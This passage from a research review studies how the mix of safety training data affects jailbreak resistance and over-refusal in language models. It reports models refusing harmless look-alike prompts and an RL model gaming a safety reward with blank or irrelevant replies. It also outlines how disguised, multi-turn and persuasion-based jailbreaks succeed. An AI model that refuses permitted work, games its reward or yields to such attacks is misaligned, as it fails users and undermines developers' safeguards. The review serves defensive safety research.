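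For the mixed versions, they alternated the attacks with harmless look-alikes from WildJailbreak, each paired with a helpful answer from the model itself. The attacks, the safe answers and their order stayed the same. The table gives the results for the 8B model. Gupta and colleagues used two test sets of disguised harmless prompts, so the column for those prompts gives a range.

| Training data | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusals, disguised harmless prompts | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
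|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Training on fewer than 1,200 attacks was enough to make a useful chat model refuse about four in five harmless prompts that looked like attacks, and about a third of ordinary prompts. In the control, training on ordinary prompts raised refusals far less, so fine-tuning in general was not the main cause. Meta's experiment used up to 100,000 safety examples and caused far fewer refusals of ordinary prompts, but it always mixed them with at least nine times as many helpful examples.

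Adding the look-alikes cut refusals of disguised harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51% across the two selections. The ASR rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest prompts, still less than half the starting rate, and from 3.1% to 7.9% with random prompts. The mixed models refuse fewer harmless prompts but let more attacks through, although Gupta and colleagues call them strictly better than the unmixed ones. The choice between them depends on how many refused stories and role plays a developer would accept to block one more attack.

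Some of the safety gain is also fragile. On WildGuardMix, another set of disguised attacks, the starting 8B model had an ASR of 3.2%. After mixing, the hard version had an ASR of 2.9%, but the random version had 4.4%, which is worse than before training. A control trained on ordinary prompts for the same length of time reached 5.0%, so fine-tuning itself seems to have weakened the model a little, and the safety data in the random version made up for only part of that.

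In the mixed versions, training on the hardest half of the attacks gave a lower ASR, while training on a random half led to fewer refusals of disguised harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on only the hardest attacks may teach the model to refuse any prompt with a similar form, whereas a broader selection may teach it to make finer distinctions.

Testing a single ratio can't show whether 1:1 is best. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a small search that combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples meant to counter over-refusal. The best balance came with 1,200 of each. This supports a roughly even split for small, specialised sets, but the safety amounts were close together, and the result is weak evidence about mixes of a million examples.

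How closely the harmless look-alikes match the attacks may matter as much as their number. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse certain political requests. When the training data paired those requests with harmless ones, refusals of similar harmless requests fell by 48 percentage points on a Qwen model and 53 on an R1 model, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points. Refusals on XSTest hardly changed. The paired examples seem to have taught the models which of these political requests to refuse, without making them less cautious elsewhere.

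Meta used the same idea for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers collected "borderline" prompts that closely resembled the adversarial ones and paired them with helpful answers. They ran multiple experiments to set the ratio of adversarial, borderline and general examples.

### One to one in reinforcement learning

A model trained with reinforcement learning can find shortcuts that are not in its training data. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before answering. On harmful prompts, the reward depended on how safe a moderation classifier rated the answer, so a thoughtful refusal, a blank reply and an irrelevant remark could all earn the full reward. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the replies became much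 shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests as well.

They responded by adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness, so that a model that refused everything would lose points. Some of these prompts were general instructions, and others came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that seem toxic. They then compared mixes in which harmful prompts made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a fixed total of 2,000 prompts.

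Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, built on that work with a 1:1 ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, but only 10% of the harmless ones were look-alikes from OR-Bench. Every 100 prompts therefore included about 50 harmful ones, 45 general instructions and five look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues used the same ratio, but 100 prompts from their mix would contain 50 disguised attacks and 50 look-alikes, with no general instructions.

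Kim and Kumar kept this mix and changed the reward. They argue that the reasoning in many safety-trained models is a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made, and that a model could judge ambiguous prompts better if it first worked out what a harmful reading would involve. On harmful prompts, they therefore rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities and the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

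The two rewards on harmful prompts conflict. When Kim and Kumar applied the sum of the two to the whole output, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, including on harmless prompts, and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. They got better results with SEAR, a model trained by applying one reward to the reasoning and the other to the answer.

The trade-off measure combines the share of attacks a model resisted with the share of harmless requests resembling attacks that it answered. SEAR scored 0.930. A model trained on the same data with a reward for the answer alone scored 0.892, and one trained with the summed rewards scored 0.910. For each method, the weights from four training runs were averaged to reduce the effect of chance variation between runs.

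The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared values, so a model that resisted every attack by refusing every request would still score 0.71. The gain from 0.892 to 0.930 is therefore not enough to determine how many refusals the method prevented. It does show that the balance between safety and refusals can change while the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts stays the same. Kim and Kumar didn't vary that ratio, so their results are not evidence that 1:1 is better than, say, 1:3. Their method also produces harmful text in the model's reasoning, which would be a problem wherever users can read it.

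### Why the best ratio differs between models

How much safety data is enough depends partly on the model that training starts from. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the 8B Llama model already resisted all 64 attempts for 52% of the sampled attacks. More examples of that kind would add little safety, but they could still make the model more likely to refuse anything that looks similar. A model with no safety training would gain much more from the same data. *FalseReject* (2025), a study of training data meant to reduce over-refusal, started from pretrained models so that built-in safety tuning wouldn't affect its results. It used about 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from its own collection.

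Model size also matters. Meta found that Llama 3 8B needed a higher proportion of safety data than Llama 3 70B to become comparably safe. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a 3B model refused 52–72% of disguised harmless prompts after 1:1 mixing, compared with 30–51% for an 8B model given the same mix, although the 3B model had started with similar or lower refusal rates.

The total amount of data changes what a ratio means. If 90% of the prompts are harmful, a set of 2,000 leaves 200 harmless ones to cover every topic on which the model might become too cautious, while a set of a million leaves 100,000. The same number of safety examples can also have very different effects. Gupta and colleagues trained on ten examples at a time. In the unmixed versions, all ten were safe answers to attacks for about 120 steps in a row, so nothing in those steps rewarded the model for helping. Meta's 1% variant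 contained a similar number of safety examples, about 1,000, among 900,000 helpful ones. In batches of 64, a safety example would appear about once every 14 batches.

The ratio therefore has to be set together with the amounts. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) varied the share of general data in the safety training mix of a small Brazilian Portuguese model from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the general share rose to 50%, then rose again to 11.8%. Safety began to weaken at 40%. These rates come from 11, 2 and 4 refusals on a 34-prompt test, so the final rise could easily be chance, though the earlier fall is harder to dismiss. When they added more harmful examples without changing the general data, over-refusal nearly doubled.

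The quality of the safety data also affects how much is useful. *DataRx* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of mathematics problems and safety data. Adding more of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis, another public safety dataset, sharply lowered the ASR, but larger amounts sometimes raised it again.

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing the answers in the safety data, without changing the number of prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only on reasons for refusing turned down fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, with or without reasons. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) tests a similar change on Llama 2 7B, raising the share of safety examples that contain explicit reflection from 0% to 100% in steps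 of 10%. False refusals fell consistently as the share rose, with no loss of safety or general performance.

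## What do direct and disguised requests each teach a model?

The comparisons so far mostly varied the amount of safety data. *WildTeaming at Scale* tests which kinds of request the data should include. The researchers trained the same model several times, each time leaving out one or more of WildJailbreak's four categories, so the results show what each category contributes.

### Leaving out one kind of example

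GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's direct prompts, both harmful and harmless. Language models then disguised them using combinations of tactics that the researchers had found in real users' chats. For each disguised harmful prompt, the researchers reused the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the direct version, so the model is trained to give the same answer to both. GPT-3.5 wrote new, helpful answers to the disguised harmless prompts.

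The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which has had no chat or safety training. They fine-tuned it for two passes on the main mix described earlier, with 300,000 general examples and 50,000 from each safety category. They had first removed refusals from the general data because some of those answers refused and then complied. The refusals still lowered the ASR on direct requests, from 59.1% to 20.8%, when a model was trained on the general data alone.

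The table shows the results of changing the safety part of the mix. The direct test has 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The disguised tests have 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

| Safety data in the mix | ASR, direct requests | ASR, disguised requests | Refusals, disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four categories | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
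| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

The full mix cut both attack success rates to a few percent, and the model refused only two more of the 250 disguised harmless prompts than it did with no safety data.

Training on direct prompts alone worked about as well as the full mix on direct requests. Its ASR of 1.9% is the lowest in that column, but the difference from the full mix is only two prompts out of 159. On disguised requests, however, the ASR fell only from 71.0% to 57.5%, so the model still answered more than half of them.

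Training on disguised prompts alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.5% on disguised requests but 20.8% on direct ones. A base model hasn't learned to refuse either kind, and this training mix had no examples of refusing direct requests, so the model did worse on them even though they should be easier to recognise. It probably came to associate refusal partly with the elaborate style of disguised prompts, which direct requests lack.

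The two mixes that contained disguised harmful prompts but no harmless ones had the lowest ASRs on disguised requests, at 0.2% and 1.0%. They also made the model refuse more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. In these mixes, nearly every prompt with an elaborate framing came with a refusal, so the model could do well in training by refusing any prompt framed that way, regardless of what the user wanted.

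Leaving out the harmless prompts had much less effect on plain requests. Models trained on the safety mixes refused between 6.4% and 10.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 8.4% for the model trained without safety data. Some of these refusals may be answers with a warning attached, which the GPT-4 judge also counted. *WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that training without harmless prompts leads to exaggerated caution, but its results show a large effect only for disguised prompts. This is probably because the 300,000 general examples are mostly ordinary requests with helpful answers, so they already teach the model to help when someone asks plainly. Few of them would look like a disguised attack. Gupta and colleagues used no general data, and their models did start refusing plain harmless prompts.

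The safety data hardly changed general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 49.3% and 49.9% for every safety mix, against 49.5% with no safety data. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with an older model's answers, the win rate fell from 75.9% to between 72.4% and 74.6%.

### A few disguised examples against many direct ones

The full mix contains more safety examples than the partial ones, so its advantage could come from size. A second experiment controls for this by comparing sets of equal size. The researchers halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples. These were drawn equally from all four categories, from only the two direct ones, or from only the two disguised ones. The last column gives results for a test whose disguises came from outside the project. It combines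 requests from HarmBench with templates from DAN, an earlier collection of human-written attacks.

| Safety examples | ASR, direct | ASR, disguised | Refusals, disguised harmless | ASR, outside disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 72.5% | 0.4% | 74.7% |
| All four categories, 2,000 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 33.7% |
| All four categories, 60,000 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% |
| Direct only, 2,000 | 7.5% | 64.0% | 0.8% | 57.7% |
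| Direct only, 60,000 | 0.6% | 57.0% | 0.8% | 46.3% |
| Disguised only, 2,000 | 32.1% | 10.8% | 7.6% | 42.0% |
| Disguised only, 60,000 | 15.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 10.7% |

Training on 2,000 examples from all four categories, about 500 of them disguised harmful prompts, lowered the ASR on disguised requests to 9.5%. Training on 60,000 direct examples, about 30,000 of them harmful, left it at 57.0%. For this model, no realistic number of direct examples would have made up for the missing disguised ones.

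Training on disguised requests helps a model refuse direct ones more than the reverse. Training on 60,000 disguised examples lowered the ASR on direct requests by more than 53 points, while training on 60,000 direct examples lowered the ASR on disguised requests by less than 16. A disguised prompt still contains the harmful request, so a model that learns to refuse it also learns something about the request, while a direct prompt can't teach it anything about disguises. Including some direct examples takes little effort and is still worthwhile, because about one direct request in six succeeded even after training on disguised ones.

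With all four categories in the mix, refusals of disguised harmless prompts fell as the safety data grew, from 8.8% with 2,000 examples to 3.2% with 60,000. The number of harmless examples grew along with the number of harmful ones, and the model seems to have got better at telling them apart. In Meta's Llama 2 experiment, false refusals rose with the amount of safety data, but Meta didn't describe adding matched harmless prompts to the safety pool.

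### Testing against disguises from elsewhere

Like many tests of this kind, the disguised test uses prompts that resemble the training data too closely. The underlying requests are new, but the same system wrote both sets of prompts using the same pool of tactics. All the prompts are also single messages. An ASR of 1.7% therefore shows that the model can handle new requests in a familiar style, which is much easier than handling an unfamiliar style.

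With 2,000 mixed examples, the ASR was 9.5% on the project's own disguised prompts but 33.7% on those from the outside test. The outside ASR fell to 14.3% as the training set grew to 60,000 examples. Much of the benefit for unfamiliar disguises therefore came after the first 2,000 examples, which someone who looked only at the project's own test might miss.

Results are weaker still when the attacker can adapt. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* describes a Llama 3.1 8B chat model fine-tuned on WildJailbreak and then attacked by PAIR, a program that revises its prompt after seeing the model's reply. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 73.8% to 67.1% according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, and from 41.9% to 31.0% according to a second classifier. By both measures, the model remained far more vulnerable than WildJailbreak's own test would suggest.

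The outside test also suggests that disguised harmless prompts can make a model safer. In the main experiment, with 300,000 general examples, the mix with only disguised harmful prompts had an outside ASR of 44.3%. Adding the disguised harmless prompts lowered it to 16.0%. The mix with all the harmful prompts had an ASR of 36.7%, compared with 14.0% for the mix with all four categories.

The extra examples don't seem to explain this. In the experiment with less general data, 10,000 disguised examples, half of them harmless, gave an outside ASR of 26.3%. The model with an ASR of 44.3% did much worse, even though it had probably trained on ten times as many disguised harmful prompts. A more plausible explanation is that a model can learn to refuse everything written in WildJailbreak's style, which works on WildJailbreak's own test but fails when the style changes. If half the prompts in that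 style are harmless, refusing by style stops working, and the model has to base its refusals on what is requested. This would also explain why adding disguised harmless prompts lowered the ASR on direct requests from 32.1% to 20.8%.

This evidence comes from one set of training runs on an old and fairly small model, and the researchers didn't set out to test the explanation. Still, it gives even developers who care only about robustness a reason to include harmless look-alikes. The benefit isn't universal, since adding look-alikes raised the ASR in experiments by Gupta and colleagues. Their starting models already had safety training and could refuse, and their test prompts came from the same public datasets as their training data or from similar ones.

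### Giving both forms of a request the same answer

A chat model that has already had safety training usually starts out like the direct-only model above, refusing the open request but answering the disguised one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of consistency, because the model already gives the right answer to the open request and only needs to give the same answer to the disguised one.

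Their simplest method has three steps:

1. Take a direct harmful request and record the current model's answer, which is normally a refusal.
2. Pair that answer with a disguised version of the same request.
3. Fine-tune the model for one pass to produce the recorded answer when it sees the disguised version.

This is ordinary SFT, except that the model itself produces the target answer. Irpan and colleagues tested the method on several of Google's Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that it made Gemini less susceptible to disguised requests. It did this better than a variant that trains the model's internal activations to match instead of its answers.

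WildJailbreak's disguised harmful examples have the same structure, since each is paired with the refusal written for its direct version. But GPT-3.5 wrote those refusals, and Irpan and colleagues warn that old answers may follow guidelines the developer has since changed, and may teach a strong model to write like a weaker one. The second problem appeared in their experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than training on the model's own answers, apart from one tie on sycophancy for the smallest model.

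If a model answers an open request for a scam email, consistency training will teach it to answer the disguised request as well. Direct examples are therefore needed to teach the model what to refuse, and disguised examples extend that refusal to other wordings. A base model needs both, while a chat model with good safety training may need mainly the disguised ones. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a training set built on this principle, with only 100 harmful prompts, each paired with disguised versions.

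### One tactic or six

If a model needs disguised examples, its developer can disguise every request in the same way or use many tactics. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *TRIDENT*, using the same harmful instructions throughout. They made three versions of the training set: one used only the Past Tense tactic, one used only ReNeLLM, and one mixed six tactics. They paired each prompt with a safe answer and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version. Their attack success rate (ASR) counts only answers that GPT-4o mini gave the highest harm score, five out of five.

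| Test | Before training | Past Tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, disguised with Past Tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, disguised with another tactic | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

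The average attack success rate over the seven tests was 37% before training, 24% and 20% for the two versions trained on one tactic, and 10% for the version trained on six. The six-tactic version had the lowest rate, or tied for the lowest, on every test.

The size of the mixed model's advantage over the single-tactic models depends on what they had trained on. The AdvBench test uses one of the six tactics, which only the mixed model had trained on, and the gap there is especially wide. Training on Past Tense alone even left the AdvBench ASR slightly higher than before. On DAN and JailbreakV, two collections of attacks from other sources, the mixed model led by 5 to 10 points, which is probably a better guide to the benefit against unfamiliar disguises.

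The disguised XSTest result is harder to explain. The disguised prompts all use Past Tense, yet the model trained only on that tactic had an ASR of 12%, compared with 3% for the mixed model. Perhaps more varied training prompts helped the mixed model recognise harmful requests despite their wording. But Wu and colleagues kept a disguised prompt in the mixed set only if it had got past Llama 3.1 8B's defences, and they don't describe such a filter for the single-tactic sets. The mixed set's disguised prompts may therefore have been harder as well as more varied, and choosing harder prompts can lower the ASR by itself.

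A second comparison in the same work partly addresses this. The researchers took 3,000 prompts from each of several public datasets. For datasets that lacked usable answers, including WildJailbreak, they wrote new ones with the method they had used for their own data. On the five tests used in both comparisons, the average ASR was about 9% for WildJailbreak's prompts and 6% for the six-tactic set, compared with 22% and 18% for the single-tactic sets. WildJailbreak's prompts had not been selected for success against Llama 3.1 8B, so difficulty for that model can't be the whole reason that varied data did better.

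Variety also helped when the requests were direct. Wu and colleagues compared training on 3,000 varied direct requests with training on two less varied sets of the same size, one rewritten in simpler vocabulary and one of requests that resembled each other. The average ASR fell from 27% before training to 12% with the varied set and 19% with each of the others. In another test, training on only two categories of harm gave slightly better protection in those two but worse protection in the other twelve.

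All of these training sets contain only harmful prompts, and so do the safety tests. Models trained on WildJailbreak's harmful-only mixes also had very low ASRs, but they refused half of the disguised harmless prompts. The comparisons are good evidence that training on varied attacks lowers the ASR, but some of that drop could come from models refusing indiscriminately.

### New prompts or a new answer format

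*Reasoned Safety Alignment* includes harmless look-alikes in its dataset, ReSA. About 63,000 of the 80,426 examples use prompts from WildJailbreak, and the other 17,000 use disguised prompts produced by three other methods, roughly half of them harmless. In the new answers, the model first writes a short summary of the answer it would give, checks it against a safety policy, and then either answers or refuses. The idea is that a disguise can hide the purpose of a request, but the purpose often becomes obvious once the model starts to answer.

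A comparison between ReSA and WildJailbreak therefore reflects two changes at once. To separate their effects, the researchers also trained a model on the 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts with the new answer format. The table shows ASR for a Qwen2.5 7B chat model, converted from the share of safe answers. The average covers one test with direct requests and seven with disguised ones. The attack methods TAP and ReNeLLM were not used to create the training data.

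| Training data | Average ASR | TAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.7% | 83.1% | 91.4% |
| WildJailbreak, original answers (262,000) | 35.1% | 59.4% | 45.1% |
| WildJailbreak prompts, new answer format (63,000) | 24.5% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Several sources, new answer format (80,000) | 10.5% | 14.4% | 15.3% |

Changing the answers lowered the average ASR by about 11 points, and adding the other sources lowered it by another 14. However, the average favours the last model because it includes attacks made with the three methods that supplied the extra prompts. On the two unfamiliar methods, changing the answers lowered the ASR by 34 points for TAP and 19 for ReNeLLM, and adding the other sources lowered it by another 11 for each. Those 11 points are still substantial because the ASR was only about 26% before the sources were added, but most of the improvement over ordinary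 WildJailbreak training came from the answers.

Even the comparison between old and new answers doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the new answers came from newer models and the researchers filtered out many of the prompts. The new format also did worse against one attack method, GPTFuzzer. The ASR, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, was 0.6% with WildJailbreak's original answers and 24.9% with the new format. It fell to 4.2% with the full dataset, which includes just 355 harmful GPTFuzzer prompts and 424 harmless ones. Adding a few hundred examples of a missing tactic can apparently make a model much more resistant, at least to that tactic.

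The full ReSA model became safer without refusing more harmless prompts. It answered 94.5% of them on average across three over-refusal tests, compared with 92.9% for the starting model and 91.7% for the model trained on WildJailbreak's original answers. However, the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell modestly with ReSA, from 78.0% to 75.5%, and fell further, to 72.1%, with the original WildJailbreak answers.

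*Reasoned Safety Alignment* claims that training on 500 examples can work about as well as training on all 80,000. The researchers drew the 500 at random and trained the Qwen model on them for 15 passes instead of two. A random sample of that size would still be varied, with about 320 disguised prompts, roughly 100 of them from the extra sources. Training also started from a chat model that already refused nearly all direct requests, unlike the Llama 2 base model in the WildJailbreak experiments.

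The tests for this result were easier, too. To save time, the researchers used only direct requests and three kinds of disguised prompt, leaving out TAP, ReNeLLM and the version of PAIR that adapts to the model under attack. By Llama Guard's count, the full ReSA model was weakest against adaptive PAIR, which succeeded about 28% of the time. The 500-example result is therefore good evidence that a chat model can learn the answer format quickly, but weaker evidence that 500 prompts are varied enough to prepare it for new kinds of attack.

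### Choosing the most varied prompts

If variety is useful, a developer with a small budget might try to pick the most varied prompts available. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*. They collected 1,494 disguised prompts from 32 papers on attacks and recorded a Mistral 7B chat model's activations, or internal numerical state, at the end of each one. Prompts from different papers often produced similar activations, so a set that looks varied to a person may be repetitive for the model.

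They then chose prompts that were far apart in this internal space. After reducing each prompt's activations to 25 numbers, they repeatedly added the prompt that maximised

```
distance to the nearest prompt already chosen
```

Suppose one candidate is 3 units from its nearest chosen prompt and another is 5 units from its nearest. The method picks the second, because it is less similar to the prompts already in the set.

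Kang and colleagues compared this with random selection when selecting 50 to 100 disguised prompts. They used two harmless examples for every harmful one and the same 20 refusal templates each time, so the two versions differed only in their disguised prompts. The table shows how many of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts each model explicitly refused, on WildJailbreak and on a second test that combines several tactics in each prompt.

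| Disguised prompts in training | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | Second test, selected | Second test, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Careful selection beat random selection at every budget tested, but never by more than 37 prompts out of 2,000 (less than two percentage points). Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 random prompts added 336 refusals on WildJailbreak and 736 on the second test. At this scale, the number of examples mattered far more than how they were selected, although the number of harmless examples also doubled. Even the best model explicitly refused only a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts. The harmless training examples were all direct, so some of the extra refusals may again be a reaction to the disguised style.

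This small gain is compatible with the much larger gains from adding tactics. A random sample from 32 papers is already varied, so a clever selection method can add little. The single-tactic sets of Wu and colleagues lacked that variety, and the direct-only WildJailbreak mix had no disguised requests at all. A developer whose prompts all come from one source would probably gain more from adding a second source than from choosing carefully within the first.

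## Why do conversations draw out more unsafe answers than single prompts?

In Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2 and other developers' chat models, just under a third of the prompts were multi-turn. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and a majority vote decided whether it was unsafe. The models tended to give unsafe answers more often in conversations than on single prompts. Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, did particularly well on single prompts but much worse in conversations. Meta's researchers attributed its good single-turn results largely to its short answers, typically one or two sentences, and suggested that a lack of multi-turn SFT data might explain the drop.

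They didn't test that suggestion. The single-turn and multi-turn sets also contained different prompts, so the multi-turn ones may simply have been harder.

Later benchmarks confirm that a model's single-turn results only partly predict how it behaves in conversation. *SafeMT* (2025), which covers models that accept images and text, reports more harmful answers in longer dialogues. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models' single-turn and multi-turn rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single prompts to first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

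There are four main explanations for why conversations draw out more unsafe answers, and each calls for different training data. More than one may be right. The user can spread a harmful purpose over messages that each look harmless. The model may follow the pattern of its earlier replies. Safety training may include too few long contexts, or the attacker may get more tries.

### Hiding the purpose and adding turns

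In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of adding turns from the effect of hiding what the user wants. They tested ten models with direct and disguised requests, each in a single message and over three turns. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each combination.

| Model | Direct, one message | Direct, three turns | Disguised, one message | Disguised, three turns |
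|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 10.9% | 1.1% | 21.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 29.6% | 38.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.6% | 1.3% | 10.5% | 29.6% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 23.0% | 25.1% | 36.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9% | 1.1% | 20.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 5.6% | 26.7% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4% | 8.2% | 23.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6% | 1.5% | 49.1% | 30.6% |
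| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 0.9% | 64.7% | 87.6% |

Averaged over the ten models, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 4% for direct requests, 5% with multiple turns alone, 32% with concealment alone and 40% with both. Concealment accounts for most of the increase. Adding turns to a concealed request raised the ASR on seven models, including GPT-4o, and lowered it on three. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

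The turns-only condition is a weak test of conversation, though, because the user only repeated an open request, and the replies in between were a stock greeting that neither helped nor refused. Repetition achieved little against most of these models, but this is weaker evidence about real conversations, where the user can build on what the model has written.

Two of the three drops disappeared when Jiang and colleagues extended the same conversations to five turns. The ASR was then higher than for the single message on nine of the ten models, and only Llama 3 8B stayed lower, at 23.2%. They suggest that small models have trouble following complex dialogue. In the answers they read, models such as Llama 3 8B sometimes misunderstood the situation and wrote meaningless plans. A low ASR of this kind reflects limited ability rather than good safety training, and it could rise as small models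 improve.

The increase in unsafe answers from adding turns could come from spreading out the request or from the cooperative replies in the conversations. Another model had written those replies, and the single-message version included only the user's messages. Extra tries can't explain the increase, because each conversation was a fixed script with one scored answer.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looks for the effect of hidden intent inside a model. It studies Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that uses single-turn examples to train a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. An automated multi-turn attacker succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one. In earlier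 tests by the defence's developers, unseen single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The multi-turn attacker had up to ten turns and ten chances to go back and retry, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

They then trained a classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, based on the activations the answers produce in the model. It was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. Next, they took the final harmful answer from each of five successful conversations and varied how many earlier turns the model saw before it. The classifier generally labelled fewer of these answers harmful as the history grew, even though their wording stayed the same. It labelled many more of them harmful when a direct request replaced the history.

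This fits the idea that a harmful purpose can go unnoticed when no single message states it. However, the evidence comes from one model and its hardened version, and from five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues picked because the attacks had succeeded. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn examples, so its results may reflect some other difference between a conversation and a single prompt.

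If hidden intent is the main problem, the training data should include conversations whose purpose becomes clear only from several messages together, with a refusal once it does. Jiang and colleagues built preference pairs from their own successful attacks for a training experiment. The data should also include harmless conversations that begin the same way, just as it should include harmless prompts that resemble single-turn attacks.

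### Consistency with earlier replies

If a model has helped so far in a conversation, another helpful reply may be the most natural continuation. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested this directly by giving eight models the same 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests, either with no history or after an invented exchange in which the model had accepted or refused an earlier request.

With no history, the models complied 75.3% of the time. Compliance fell to 57.8% after an invented refusal and rose to 81.0% after an invented acceptance. The refusal had about three times as much effect, though compliance had less room to rise than to fall. The earlier request didn't need to be related to the new one. In a subset of 160 cases, compliance was 42% after a refusal, 68% after an unrelated acceptance and 77% after a related one. The models still helped with 397 out of 400 plainly harmless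 requests after a refusal.

These requests were ambiguous, so a helpful answer isn't necessarily unsafe. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used requests about making regulated drugs. Across 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models, persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The strongest of the seven techniques, commitment, used a scripted earlier reply in which the model had complied. On GPT-5 mini, it raised the share of requests that the model didn't refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%.

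An earlier helpful reply doesn't always make a model more likely to comply with the next request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for mildly critical opinions about types of institution. When the model had first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic, compliance fell in all nine, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Perhaps complying with a doubtful request sets a precedent for the next one, while answering a neutral question sets no precedent for giving a contentious opinion.

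The effect of an earlier refusal also varied by model. An unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five other models. Jordan's requests were for opinions, which carry little risk, so these figures don't show how the models would handle a request for a scam email. They do suggest that the same conversation could make one company's model more cautious and another's less so.

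Bullwinkel and colleagues found little sign that a model gives its own words the special weight that the term "consistency" suggests. When they presented a whole conversation as a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own, their classifier gave nearly identical results. When they hid the earlier replies from the model, the classifier rated the final answer as more harmful in some conversations, while in others little changed. The content of the replies can therefore affect the result, but their apparent author made almost no difference in these five conversations.

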